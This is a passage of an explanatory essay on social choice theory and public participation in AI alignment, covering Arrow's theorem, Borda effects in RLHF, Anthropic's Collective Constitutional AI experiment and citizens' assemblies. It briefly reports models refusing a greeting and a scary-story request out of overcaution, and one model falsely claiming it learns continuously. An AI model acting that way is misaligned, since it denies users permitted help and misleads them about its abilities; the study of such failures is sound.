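In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking, and asked for four things:

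1. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The result ranks every pair of options and contains no cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

When there are at least three options, the only procedure that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's preferences always prevail.

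Any other rule has to violate at least one condition. Ranking options by head-to-head majorities violates the ban on cycles. The Borda count violates independence. With the 23 voters, it places "information only" above "full help" by 24 points to 20, but if the convener removes "refusal" from the ballot and nobody changes their mind, "full help" wins by 12 to 11. So a convener who knows roughly how people will vote can reverse the order of two options by adding or removing another one.

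According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to give up some independence and look for a rule whose violations of it do little harm. One kind of violation that matters for AI involves *clones*, options that nearly everyone ranks next to each other. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. The majority splits 26% to 26% between the floors, so the Indian restaurant wins under plurality with 48%.

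Under the Borda count, a clone can have the opposite effect and help the option it copies. Suppose three of five members prefer full help to refusal, so full help wins. The losing side then proposes a ruder version of the refusal, which everyone ranks just below the polite one. Full help now gets two points from each of its three supporters, or six in total. The polite refusal gets one point from each of those three members and two from each of the others, or seven in total, and wins.

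This matters for training because a language model often produces several answers that are nearly the same. Conitzer and colleagues report that some standard forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback implicitly use the Borda count. Engineers fit one model of "quality" to everyone's comparisons, as if all the raters shared a single standard and differed only by random error, and this combines the judgements without anyone deciding to use the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that such methods violate desirable properties under certain conditions. Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the same answers and combining the rankings by a stated rule before training. Arrow's theorem still applies, but critics can at least see which rule the developer chose.

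Under every reasonable voting rule, members can also sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she is honest, the average is 5. If she gives it 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wanted. Using the median removes this incentive, because the median is 6 either way. But the median also doesn't reflect how strongly she objects, so a developer that uses it needs another way to protect people with strong objections.

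Arrow's theorem applies to any group that ranks options, including the company's drafting team or a committee of ethicists, although it is sometimes taken as a reason to prefer direct specification. A single author avoids it only by being a dictator in the theorem's sense, and the problem may return if she writes several principles. Conitzer and colleagues point out that principles can be treated as voters ranking a system's possible answers. Combining the rankings given by principles of helpfulness, lawfulness and protecting the vulnerable could produce a cycle among three answers, just as combining three people's rankings could.

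### Consistent members, inconsistent majorities

A panel may want to give reasons for its rule, so that engineers know how to apply it to new cases. Voting on the reasons creates another problem, which philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three members agree that the assistant should restrict its help with travel only if relatives are likely to misuse that help to press a sick person, and such misuse would be grave. They vote as follows:

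| Member | Is misuse likely? | Would it be grave? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority thinks that misuse is likely and grave, accepts that this would justify a restriction, but votes against the restriction. Conitzer and colleagues cite Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2002 work on such cases as a warning about naive aggregation.

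The convener can avoid the contradiction by letting the members vote only on the premises and deriving the rule from the results. The assistant would then restrict its help, although two of the three members oppose this. Or the convener can count only the votes on the restriction. The assistant then helps, as most members want, but the panel can't give the engineers a coherent set of reasons. If the company later adds a feature that books flights, the engineers won't know whether the panel would consider it too dangerous.

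Deriving the rule from the premises has one advantage for a specification, which is that a later panel can check whether misuse turned out to be likely. But it also gives Eli a reason to misreport his judgement. If he says misuse is unlikely, that premise fails by two votes to one, and he gets the unrestricted assistant he wants.

The same problem arises when experts judge the facts and citizens judge the values. If experts decide that misuse is likely and citizens decide that it would be grave, a rule against helping follows automatically, even if most people in both groups think the assistant should help. That may be acceptable, but the convener should tell both groups beforehand that nobody will vote on the conclusion.

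### Agreement that is too thin to apply

Panels often avoid contradictions by agreeing on something general. The 100 adults might vote unanimously that the assistant must respect people's autonomy and protect the vulnerable. The son's supporters can cite autonomy and his critics can cite protection, so the engineers still don't know what to do.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the position of an AI model applying such a text to that of a judge. Statutes and earlier cases often support several decisions equally well, so the judge chooses between them on grounds of justice or policy. A model that applies "protect the vulnerable" to the son's mother has to make a similar choice. If the panel has left the question open, the decision passes to the model and to whoever trained it. Caputo regards some discretion as necessary, but a panel may give away more of the decision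 than it realises.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad norms such as helpfulness and harmlessness work for ordinary requests but fail when the norms conflict, when people with a legitimate stake disagree, or when the system lacks information it needs. The son's request involves all three, and the information the assistant lacks is whether his mother knows he is asking.

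Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts of this kind and collected answers from four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 answers dealt properly with the difficulty, for example by asking for missing information or setting out the competing positions, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The other answers often looked acceptable when judged only as finished replies. The prompts were synthetic, and Bao and colleagues call the test a demonstration rather than a benchmark, so the percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The test also didn't compare vague principles with precise ones.

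People and models may also use vague wording because it avoids a quarrel. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) warns that language models may converge on "safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield."

General principles are still useful. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating AI constitutions, cites an experiment in which Kundu and colleagues trained models on a few general principles about what is good for humanity. The resulting assistants were relatively harmless, but more specific principles were better for steering particular kinds of behaviour. A panel could therefore rely on general principles for most requests and spend its time on the few topics where those principles conflict.

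For those topics, it could also decide example cases. The members might vote that the assistant should explain the foreign law to the son, and that it should not book a journey his mother doesn't know about. These decisions would work like precedents. People who disagree about autonomy in general may still agree about the booking. Engineers might still disagree about whether translating the clinic's letter is more like explaining the law or booking the journey, but that is a much narrower question.

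### How much arbitrariness to accept

Deliberation can make the result depend less on the voting rule, even if it doesn't produce agreement. Eight of the 23 members ranked the information-only option last, perhaps because they thought it would send the mother abroad badly prepared. Suppose the discussion persuades them that it is a reasonable compromise, and they move it up to second without changing their first choice. The information-only option then beats full help by 15 to 8 and refusal by 17 to 6. It also wins under plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs.

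This happens because the members now see the options as points on a line, from refusal through information only to full help, and nobody puts the middle option last. They still disagree about the best answer, but a cycle is impossible. Anyone who prefers full help to information only must rank refusal last, so if a majority prefers full help to information only, the same majority prefers it to refusal. The same reasoning rules out a cycle in the other direction.

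Deliberation may not have this effect, though. A discussion about how much the assistant should help could raise a second question, such as whether a company should keep records of these conversations. Members would then weigh two questions instead of one, and new cycles could appear.

A convener can also leave some questions to local choice. If a group can't agree on a restaurant, Conitzer and colleagues say, it may do better to split up than to force a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes. Similarly, a developer could offer different versions of an assistant. It could divide people by country before asking them anything, or ask first and then group people who agree. But this may divide people unnecessarily, versions with different aims may come into conflict, and a government may need one system for everybody. Like a market in differently aligned assistants, separate versions also do little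 for people such as the mother, who don't make the choice.

A single assistant can sometimes represent several views. Some voting rules choose a small set of answers that together reflect what the voters want, and the assistant could present these as a list. This would work well if the son asked whether assisted dying is wrong, but not if he asked the assistant to book the flight, because it can only do so or not.

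Some choices will remain arbitrary, which is tolerable if the convener fixes the voting rule before anyone knows which option it favours. Countries have to choose which side of the road to drive on, and nobody thinks the choice is unfair just because the other side would have worked equally well. The voting rule, unlike the order in which Ann and Ben learned their facts, doesn't affect what anyone thinks, so the convener can also recount the same ballots under several rules and publish the results. The choice of rule did no harm if they all produce the same winner, but if they don't, the developer shouldn't claim that the public wanted the winner and has reason to hold another vote soon.

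Fixing the rule in advance gives less protection when the convener can predict the votes. A company with a good opinion poll could work out which rule favours its preferred option and announce that rule early. An outside body could choose the rule instead, or the convener could draw it by lot from several reasonable ones.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that had already held public assemblies on AI, ran the whole process from a public vote to a trained model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Collective Constitutional AI* as, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

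A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region, but could not match them on race. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues thought the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about two in five had not, and some who had would still have failed the screening, even though the assistant's rules could affect all of these people.

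Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Here, they had to vote on up to 30 statements before adding one. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but with 1,002 people the average is about 38. There were about 34 votes per submitted statement.

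After moderation, 275 statements remained, so someone who cast 38 votes could have voted on at most one in seven of them. Participants did not discuss the statements with each other. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls this an "online deliberation process", but Huang and colleagues list real deliberation between participants as a possible improvement. *Criticisms of the Methodology*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, reports a related complaint that Polis does not make clear whether it surveys opinions or develops a consensus, especially as participants may see results while they are still voting. *Computing Consensus*, a 2026 article about the same organisation, argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy also promote a particular idea of what democracy is.

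### Scoring agreement across groups

The researchers could have kept the statements with the most support overall. They instead used *group-aware consensus*, a score defined by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, which is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Polis first compares everyone's votes and places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map. It then divides the map into groups. For each statement $s$, it estimates the probability that a random member of each group $g$ agrees, and multiplies these probabilities:

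$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The estimated probability of agreement for a group is the number who agree divided by the number who voted. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* suggests adding 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the number who voted, which avoids dividing by zero and gives a group with no votes a probability of one half.

Suppose Polis finds a group of 80 people and a group of 20. If 72 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 agree with a statement, its score is

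$$\frac{73}{82} \times \frac{5}{22} \approx 0.20$$

If 56 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 agree with another statement, its score is

$$\frac{57}{82} \times \frac{15}{22} \approx 0.47$$

The first statement has 76 supporters in total and the second has 70, but the second scores more than twice as high because most people in both groups accept it.

The score protects groups that vote differently on many statements, and these may not be the people a particular rule affects. Suppose all 15 disabled members oppose the rule that the assistant must refuse anyone who mentions a disability, and the other 85 members support it. If the disabled members vote like everyone else on most subjects, Polis might place them all in the group of 80. Then 65 of the 80 and all 20 of the others support the rule, and it scores about 0.77. If Polis put the disabled members in their own group, the rule would score about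 0.06 with the same votes.

The result also depends on how the groups' levels of agreement are combined. Instead of multiplying them, a convener could use the lowest level in any group. Suppose 95% of one group and 60% of another support one statement, while 70% of each group supports a second. Multiplying favours the first statement, by 0.57 to 0.49, but taking the lowest figure favours the second, by 0.70 to 0.60. The score is therefore a voting rule, and other reasonable rules would select different principles.

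In Anthropic's experiment, Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. The 275 statements scored 0.64 on average, ranging from 0.04 to 0.96. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's own constitution, which they called the Standard constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each to pass. If Polis had found three groups, 85% agreement in each would have given a score of 0.61. The researchers set the cut-off by counting ideas, so a different number of groups could have changed which ideas were on the list without necessarily shortening it.

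### From statements to principles

Three people independently merged similar statements, then settled their differences by consensus. For example, they combined "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" with two other statements about discrimination. The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers, because constitutional AI trains on such comparisons. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

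This turned some participants' strict limits into preferences. Someone who says that the AI should not say racist things is asking for a prohibition, but an instruction to choose the response that least encourages racism only ranks two answers, so one is chosen even if both are bad.

The Public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the Standard constitution. The researchers found that about half of the concepts overlapped. The Public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often encouraged good behaviour instead of discouraging bad behaviour. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles about avoiding medical advice and being unobjectionable to children.

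Part of the overlap may come from the researchers' own examples. They gave participants 21 *seed statements* as examples of what to write, seven of them based on the Standard constitution. At least nine of the 21 are recognisable in the Public constitution, including five of those seven. One, about rights to freedom and fair treatment, appears almost word for word. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. They may be right, since participants had to agree with a seed for it to survive and might have written something similar themselves. But the seeds still make the 50% overlap weaker evidence that the public independently shares the company's values.

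The researchers also found little polarisation. They measured it as one minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so a score of 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, the score a statement gets if 80% agree and 5% disagree. Huang and colleagues think this suggests that public participation could transcend partisan divides. A less hopeful explanation is that many statements were easy to accept. For example, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", "is most worthwhile" and "is most acceptable".

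The procedure left out a hard choice that participants faced. One seed statement put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups, so the Public constitution contains no principle on whether the individual or the collective matters more.

It would not settle the son's request either. Principles about helpfulness and human autonomy favour helping him, but those about obeying the law and discouraging unlawful acts favour refusing, since assisted dying is illegal where he lives. A grader might also apply the principle against showing users how to harm themselves. Huang and colleagues say they did not decide how to trade off conflicting principles and left this to the model. In constitutional AI, a model that compares two answers is given some of the principles rather than a ranking of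 them all, so its choice in the son's case could depend on which ones it is given.

### What the two models did

The researchers trained one model on each constitution, using the same data and settings for both. They used smaller models, which kept costs down. The table gives the main results. The last two rows are *Elo scores*, ratings calculated from how often people preferred one model's answers to another's.

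| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

So the public's principles did not make the model less capable. The Standard model did better on harmlessness, but the difference is only just statistically significant. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer the Standard model's answer about 53% of the time.

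The Public model showed less social bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of a test that measures whether models fall back on stereotypes when they can't answer a question from the information given. The reductions were especially large for disability and physical appearance, and the emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small. The researchers trained only one model on each text, so it's hard to say how much two models trained on the same text would have differed.

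The Public model was trained on the public's rules, but its answers to a set of opinion-poll questions matched those of Americans less well than the Standard model's did, by two or three percentage points for every political group. The participants had asked for impartiality, and the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. People may want an assistant that doesn't share their views, but such an assistant would score poorly on a test of how well it reflects their opinions.

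Training a model on a vague principle can produce behaviour that the people who wrote it probably didn't intend. The Public constitution prefers the response that is "least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused and the Standard model wrote one. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered that it was designed to learn continuously, while the Standard model correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences. Participants who wanted an AI to improve presumably didn't want it to exaggerate its abilities. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour, which could catch such problems before training.

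Other differences were closer to what the public had asked for. The Public model explained why the moon landings were real, whereas the Standard model said it had no view. But the researchers chose prompts they expected to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI*, how well such models follow specific principles was still an open question in 2025. The experiment therefore shows that changing the constitution can change a model's behaviour, but not that the behaviour reliably matches what participants voted for.

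### Choices the researchers made themselves

Anthropic published a long list of its judgement calls, reasoning that developers usually don't disclose them. The table combines that list with the judgement calls in Huang and colleagues' paper. The researchers considered some of the alternatives, and others follow from the problems they reported.

| Decision | What the researchers did | What they could have done |
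|---|---|---|
| Whose views count | Sampled US adults | Recruited in other countries or through AI affinity groups |
| Screening | Required some familiarity with generative AI | Taught newcomers about it first |
| Platform | Used Polis | Used a rival platform, for which they had built a prototype |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21, seven based on Anthropic's text | Chosen a different set |
| Moderation | Removed about three quarters of the submissions | Let participants review the removals |
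| Selection | Kept 95 ideas with the highest consensus scores | Kept every statement and given popular ones more weight |
| Duplicates | Merged them | Kept them, so that ideas many people proposed counted for more |
| Wording | Rewrote statements as comparisons | Inserted the original words into a standard template |
| Training prompts | Used the same prompts for both models | Written prompts relevant to the public's principles |
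| Balance in training | Reduced the weight of data about harmlessness | Chosen another weight |
| Evaluation | Relied mostly on existing tests | Tested whether each model followed its constitution |

Some of these decisions look technical but affect users as much as a principle does. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologising for being inappropriate and harmful. The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness. No participant voted on that weight, although the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm is what people disagree about in the son's case.

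Moderation also involved judgements about values. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria the two organisations had agreed in advance. It removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not report anything. That is reasonable, but the statement also expressed a view about whether an assistant should protect its user's privacy or help the police. A later model with access to email could report such activity, and the published principles would not show that anyone had proposed it.

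Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that people need a say over the categories and the aggregation rule, as well as a chance to give opinions. He describes a project on images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, reduced them in workshops to six criteria, such as safety and inclusivity, and then made 37,710 comparisons between images. To train a model, the researchers used majority votes to turn judgements on several criteria into pairs of better and worse images. People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than not, but many comparisons came out neutral. A neutral answer may mean that two images are equally good, or that one is safer and the other more welcoming, a difference that a forced choice hides.

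Nobody can remove all these decisions, since any group that writes a text must select and reword. But the convener can check how much each decision matters, as Huang and colleagues recommend for future work. For example, researchers could repeat the selection with a lower cut-off or a different number of groups, and see which principles appear every time. Those principles can reasonably be said to represent the participants, while any that appear under only one setting are partly a result of the researchers' choices.

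Participants could also vote on the finished text. Huang and colleagues describe no such vote, so the people who wrote "AI should not" never said whether "choose the response that least" meant the same thing to them. This vote could also include the model's draft answers to a few difficult requests, such as the son's. Someone might approve every principle but reject an answer, which would show the researchers that the text needed more work before they trained a model on it.

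## Giving the result authority and preventing capture

Even if the 100 adults approve the finished text and the model's draft answer to the son, the developer can decline to train the model on the text. It can also adopt the text and drop the panel a year later. The members' authority depends on who can refuse their result and what consequences follow a refusal.

### Five roles and six levels

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale measures how much of a decision a *unilateral authority* has handed to a democratic process. A unilateral authority, such as a company or regulator, can decide something without anyone else's approval. It can hand over five roles: informing its decisions, specifying them in full, making them binding, starting the process automatically, and governing the process itself (*metagovernance*). Each level above zero adds one role.

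| Level | Role added | What it would mean for the panel on assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The developer writes the rule alone |
| L1 | Informing | The developer consults a panel when it likes, then writes its own rule |
| L2 | Specifying | The panel writes a usable rule, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a process fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binding | The developer must apply the rule if it is feasible and answers the question asked |
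| L4 | Initiating | A new binding panel meets automatically, for example before each major model release |
| L5 | Metagovernance | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

An organisation can be at several levels at once. It might let a panel decide whether to release a model but keep the power to veto that decision (L2), while letting panels make binding revisions to the text it trains models on (L4). It can also make a decision binding for only two years, or only until a model passes some test.

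Ovadya and colleagues don't treat a higher level as automatically better, because an authority can bind itself to a badly made decision. Before moving up, the authority should check that the process is representative, informed and hard to manipulate, that the organisation can carry out the results, and that the public knows about the process and is willing to take part. Moving from L1 to L2 also demands more of the members. "Be careful with vulnerable people" is a reasonable recommendation at L1, but it is too vague for engineers to implement.

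The scale measures the power an authority has handed over, but a company can usually take that power back. Suppose the developer announces that its panel is binding, but its board can repeal the announcement next year and no member can sue. The developer still has a veto and would risk only some embarrassment by using it. Ovadya and colleagues partly address this by asking whether the authority can bind itself technically or legally. A contract with an outside body that could go to court would constrain the developer more than an announcement.

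The exception for feasibility can also let the company veto the panel's decision without openly rejecting it. If the panel says the assistant must find out whether the mother knows about the trip, the company's engineers may reply that no model can do this reliably. They may be right, but the panel needs its own technical adviser to check. A later panel could review such refusals, which is the kind of task that *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) assigns to assemblies.

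### What OpenAI and Anthropic have handed over

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to prototype ways of asking the public about AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), recalls advising the program and complains that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The grants paid for developing methods, so the program produced no public decision that OpenAI could accept or refuse.

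For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behaviour. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some of the passages where they did not. The study is at L1 because OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution in 2023 produced a research model. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a deployed model, so the experiment arguably informed a real decision. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its assistant, Claude. According to Landemore, a few Anthropic employees wrote it with help from Claude and some outside experts, and Claude's users had no part in it. If so, the constitution that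 governs the actual product is at L0, because consulting experts isn't a democratic process.

Anthropic could have reached more people. Landemore says that in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, about 80 times as many people as took part in the 2023 experiment. But the questions included how they use AI and what they hope to use it for, and a company can ask such questions without giving anyone a say over its rules. Landemore asks Anthropic to open the next revision of the constitution to the people it affects.

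A company's constitution may also not apply to the most important uses of its AI. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the California Law Review, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, and Anthropic sued. The limits were in a contract, not in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic acknowledges doesn't govern military deployments. Even if citizens had written that constitution, they would have had no say over Claude's use in war.

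### Citizens who were not selected

If a developer reaches L3, its users must live with a rule made by 100 people they did not choose. The philosopher Cristina Lafont presses this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). People who want mini-publics to make binding decisions usually argue that the members resemble the population, so they conclude what everyone would have concluded. Lafont replies that deliberation is meant to change the members' opinions, so afterwards those opinions no longer resemble the population's.

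Suppose 60% of the public oppose helping the son, and so do 60 of the panel's 100 members when they arrive. After the hearings, 65 members support helping him. A woman outside the panel who still objects now has to accept a view that most of her fellow citizens don't hold. The convener tells her that she would have changed her mind if she had been there. But 35 members heard the same witnesses and still objected, and she can't know whether she would have been one of them. She also can't vote the members out, as she could a legislator. The convener is asking her for what Lafont calls *blind deference*.

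Nearly everyone affected by a panel's decisions has had no say in them. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends panels by the argument from coercion, which holds that people need a say in the rules that restrict them. It is less serious for someone who claims only that panels make good decisions, but then the panel needs a good record, as a surgeon does.

Lafont would keep mini-publics but have them address the public, for instance by showing voters that informed people like themselves reject a law, and leave the voters to judge the reasons. On this view, the panel on assisted dying should publish its arguments and try to persuade people before anyone writes its conclusion into an AI assistant.

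In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore defends choosing representatives by lottery. She argues that elections favour people with money, connections and confidence, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving. But that chance may be very small. In a country of 50 million adults, ten panels of 100 every year for 50 years would have 50,000 seats, enough for one adult in a thousand. Equal chances are a good reason to think the selection was fair, but they give the other 999 little reason to feel that they took part.

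In a different defence, her 2026 essay, she concedes that a constitution drafted with input from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women. Later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the documents. This is a reason to begin with an imperfect procedure, but it does less to explain why an excluded person should obey the result in the meantime, since women had good grounds to complain as long as they were excluded.

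Both Lafont and Landemore could accept a referendum on what a panel recommends. In Ireland a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two thirds of voters voted to repeal it in 2018. In 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that followed another assembly's work on gender equality, with roughly 68% and 74% voting no. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the vote on that amendment didn't directly test support for what the assembly had recommended. Still, the 2024 results show that the public can refuse a change that an assembly supports.

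A developer would struggle to organise a fair referendum. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Landemore, and could presumably put a question to all of them. But the mother isn't a user, and the company would run the ballot under its own rules.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on sortition and deliberation. It recommends studying enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A practical version of this objection is that a panel breaks up after a few weekends, leaving nobody to notice if the developer changes the rule. Patients' associations and trade unions last longer, so the convener could give them the power to call a new panel when they have evidence of a breach. This would also move the procedure towards L4.

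### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Blind deference gets worse as the population grows, but some decisions about AI affect everyone. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, wanted ordinary people chosen by lot to help govern the technology. Landemore now doubts that there is time to begin with in-person assemblies around the world. She proposes three stages at different speeds:

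1. AI companies use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what the technology should and should never do, and combine the answers into a draft within months. The results can show regional differences, for example between people who put data privacy first and people who put development first.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
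3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The resulting constitution would bind governments and companies as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does: no court could enforce it, but people could cite it against those who flout it. Landemore accepts that many signatories violate the Declaration daily. Landemore also suggests that a company or country that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to arrangements for supplying chips. Whoever controls the research or the chips would have to impose that penalty, and might have their own reasons for sparing a particular country.

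A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) applied the idea to the speed of development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower progress in AI models and promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues anyway, because each company fears its rivals and the US and Chinese governments fear each other.

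They compare this with a *stag hunt*, a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter takes the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose a company values a slowdown that all its rivals keep at 10, racing at 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races at 0. It does better by slowing down if it thinks the chance that every rival will keep the agreement is above 60%. With four rivals who are each 85% likely to keep it, independently of each other, the chance is

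$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52$$

and the company races. If inspections raise each figure to 95%, the chance becomes $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, and the company slows down. Nobody had to threaten it.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If racing alone while everyone else slows down were worth 12, the company would be in a *prisoner's dilemma*. It would do better by racing whatever it believed about its rivals, and proof of their restraint would only make racing more attractive. Landemore and Tang think the real situation is a stag hunt, because a temporary lead might end up ruining everyone, including the leader. A government that expects a lasting military advantage and thinks the danger is exaggerated would disagree. Two rival governments could also see the payoffs differently, so that one is playing a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

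Landemore and Tang argue that rivals in AI development need verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and of national governments. The assembly, instead of the companies, could set risk thresholds. But its members couldn't inspect a model themselves, so they would have to rely on somebody's evaluators. Members from the United States and China would also return to countries whose governments care about the outcome.

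A small version already exists. According to DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026), a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly of 105 people, selected by lottery, first met on 17 January 2026 to discuss climate and food, and is due to discuss AI later in the year. Each member represents about 78 million people.

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects that no global public authority has "teeth". It would rather build up public participation near the communities where AI systems operate. The objection is strong against a global assembly that writes an AI assistant's principles, because a company that prefers its own text can ignore the result. It is weaker for a stag hunt, in which the players want to cooperate and lack only assurance that the others will too. The case for a global assembly on the pace of AI development therefore depends heavily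 on whether Landemore and Tang are right that the race is a stag hunt.

### Ways to bind a developer

A legislature has the authorisation that a panel lacks, because voters chose it and can remove it. It could turn the panel's text into law or require developers to convene panels. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regard the documents that encode a model's values as the most effective place to influence alignment, but say that regulating their contents in the United States raises First Amendment problems. A law dictating what an assistant says about assisted dying would be especially vulnerable to challenge. A law requiring a developer to consult the public and publish its reply might be more likely to survive, because it doesn't dictate content, though a company could still challenge it.

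Governments can also use their purchasing power. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, with conditions in government contracts to give developers a reason to adopt its work, but leaves the precise design for others to analyse. Governments already buy a good deal of AI. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, mention an assistant for California's state employees, software that summarises bills for North Dakota's legislators, and a system that helps a Los Angeles court with research and drafting. They argue that the public deserves a say over the values of such systems, which is easy to accept for systems used by courts.

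A condition in a contract binds only developers who want the contract. If complying would cost a company more than the government pays, it will sell elsewhere. It might also build a separate version for the government and leave the son's assistant unchanged. And the official who signs the contract may use the same power for other ends. McMullan and Frazier list procurement rules among the ways the US government has recently tried to dictate models' values, and the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic shows how much pressure a large customer can apply. To protect a council's text from this, a statute would have to stop agencies from adding their own demands.

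Public participation could also enter through the United Nations. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Multistakeholder engagement was a recurring theme, but this usually means inviting organisations rather than people chosen by lot. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), proposes that such meetings have "docking points", slots in the programme when delegates must hear and consider the results of public deliberations from around the world. At the end of July, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign published recommendations for the next dialogue, and in September it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

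A docking point would put the public at L1, where governments could listen without acting on what they heard. Davies expects participation to make governance more resistant to capture and to get past deadlock between states, but the experience of one advisory track can't establish that yet. The docking point may be most useful for collecting the views of people in countries where no developer has an office and the national parliament has little influence over the companies.

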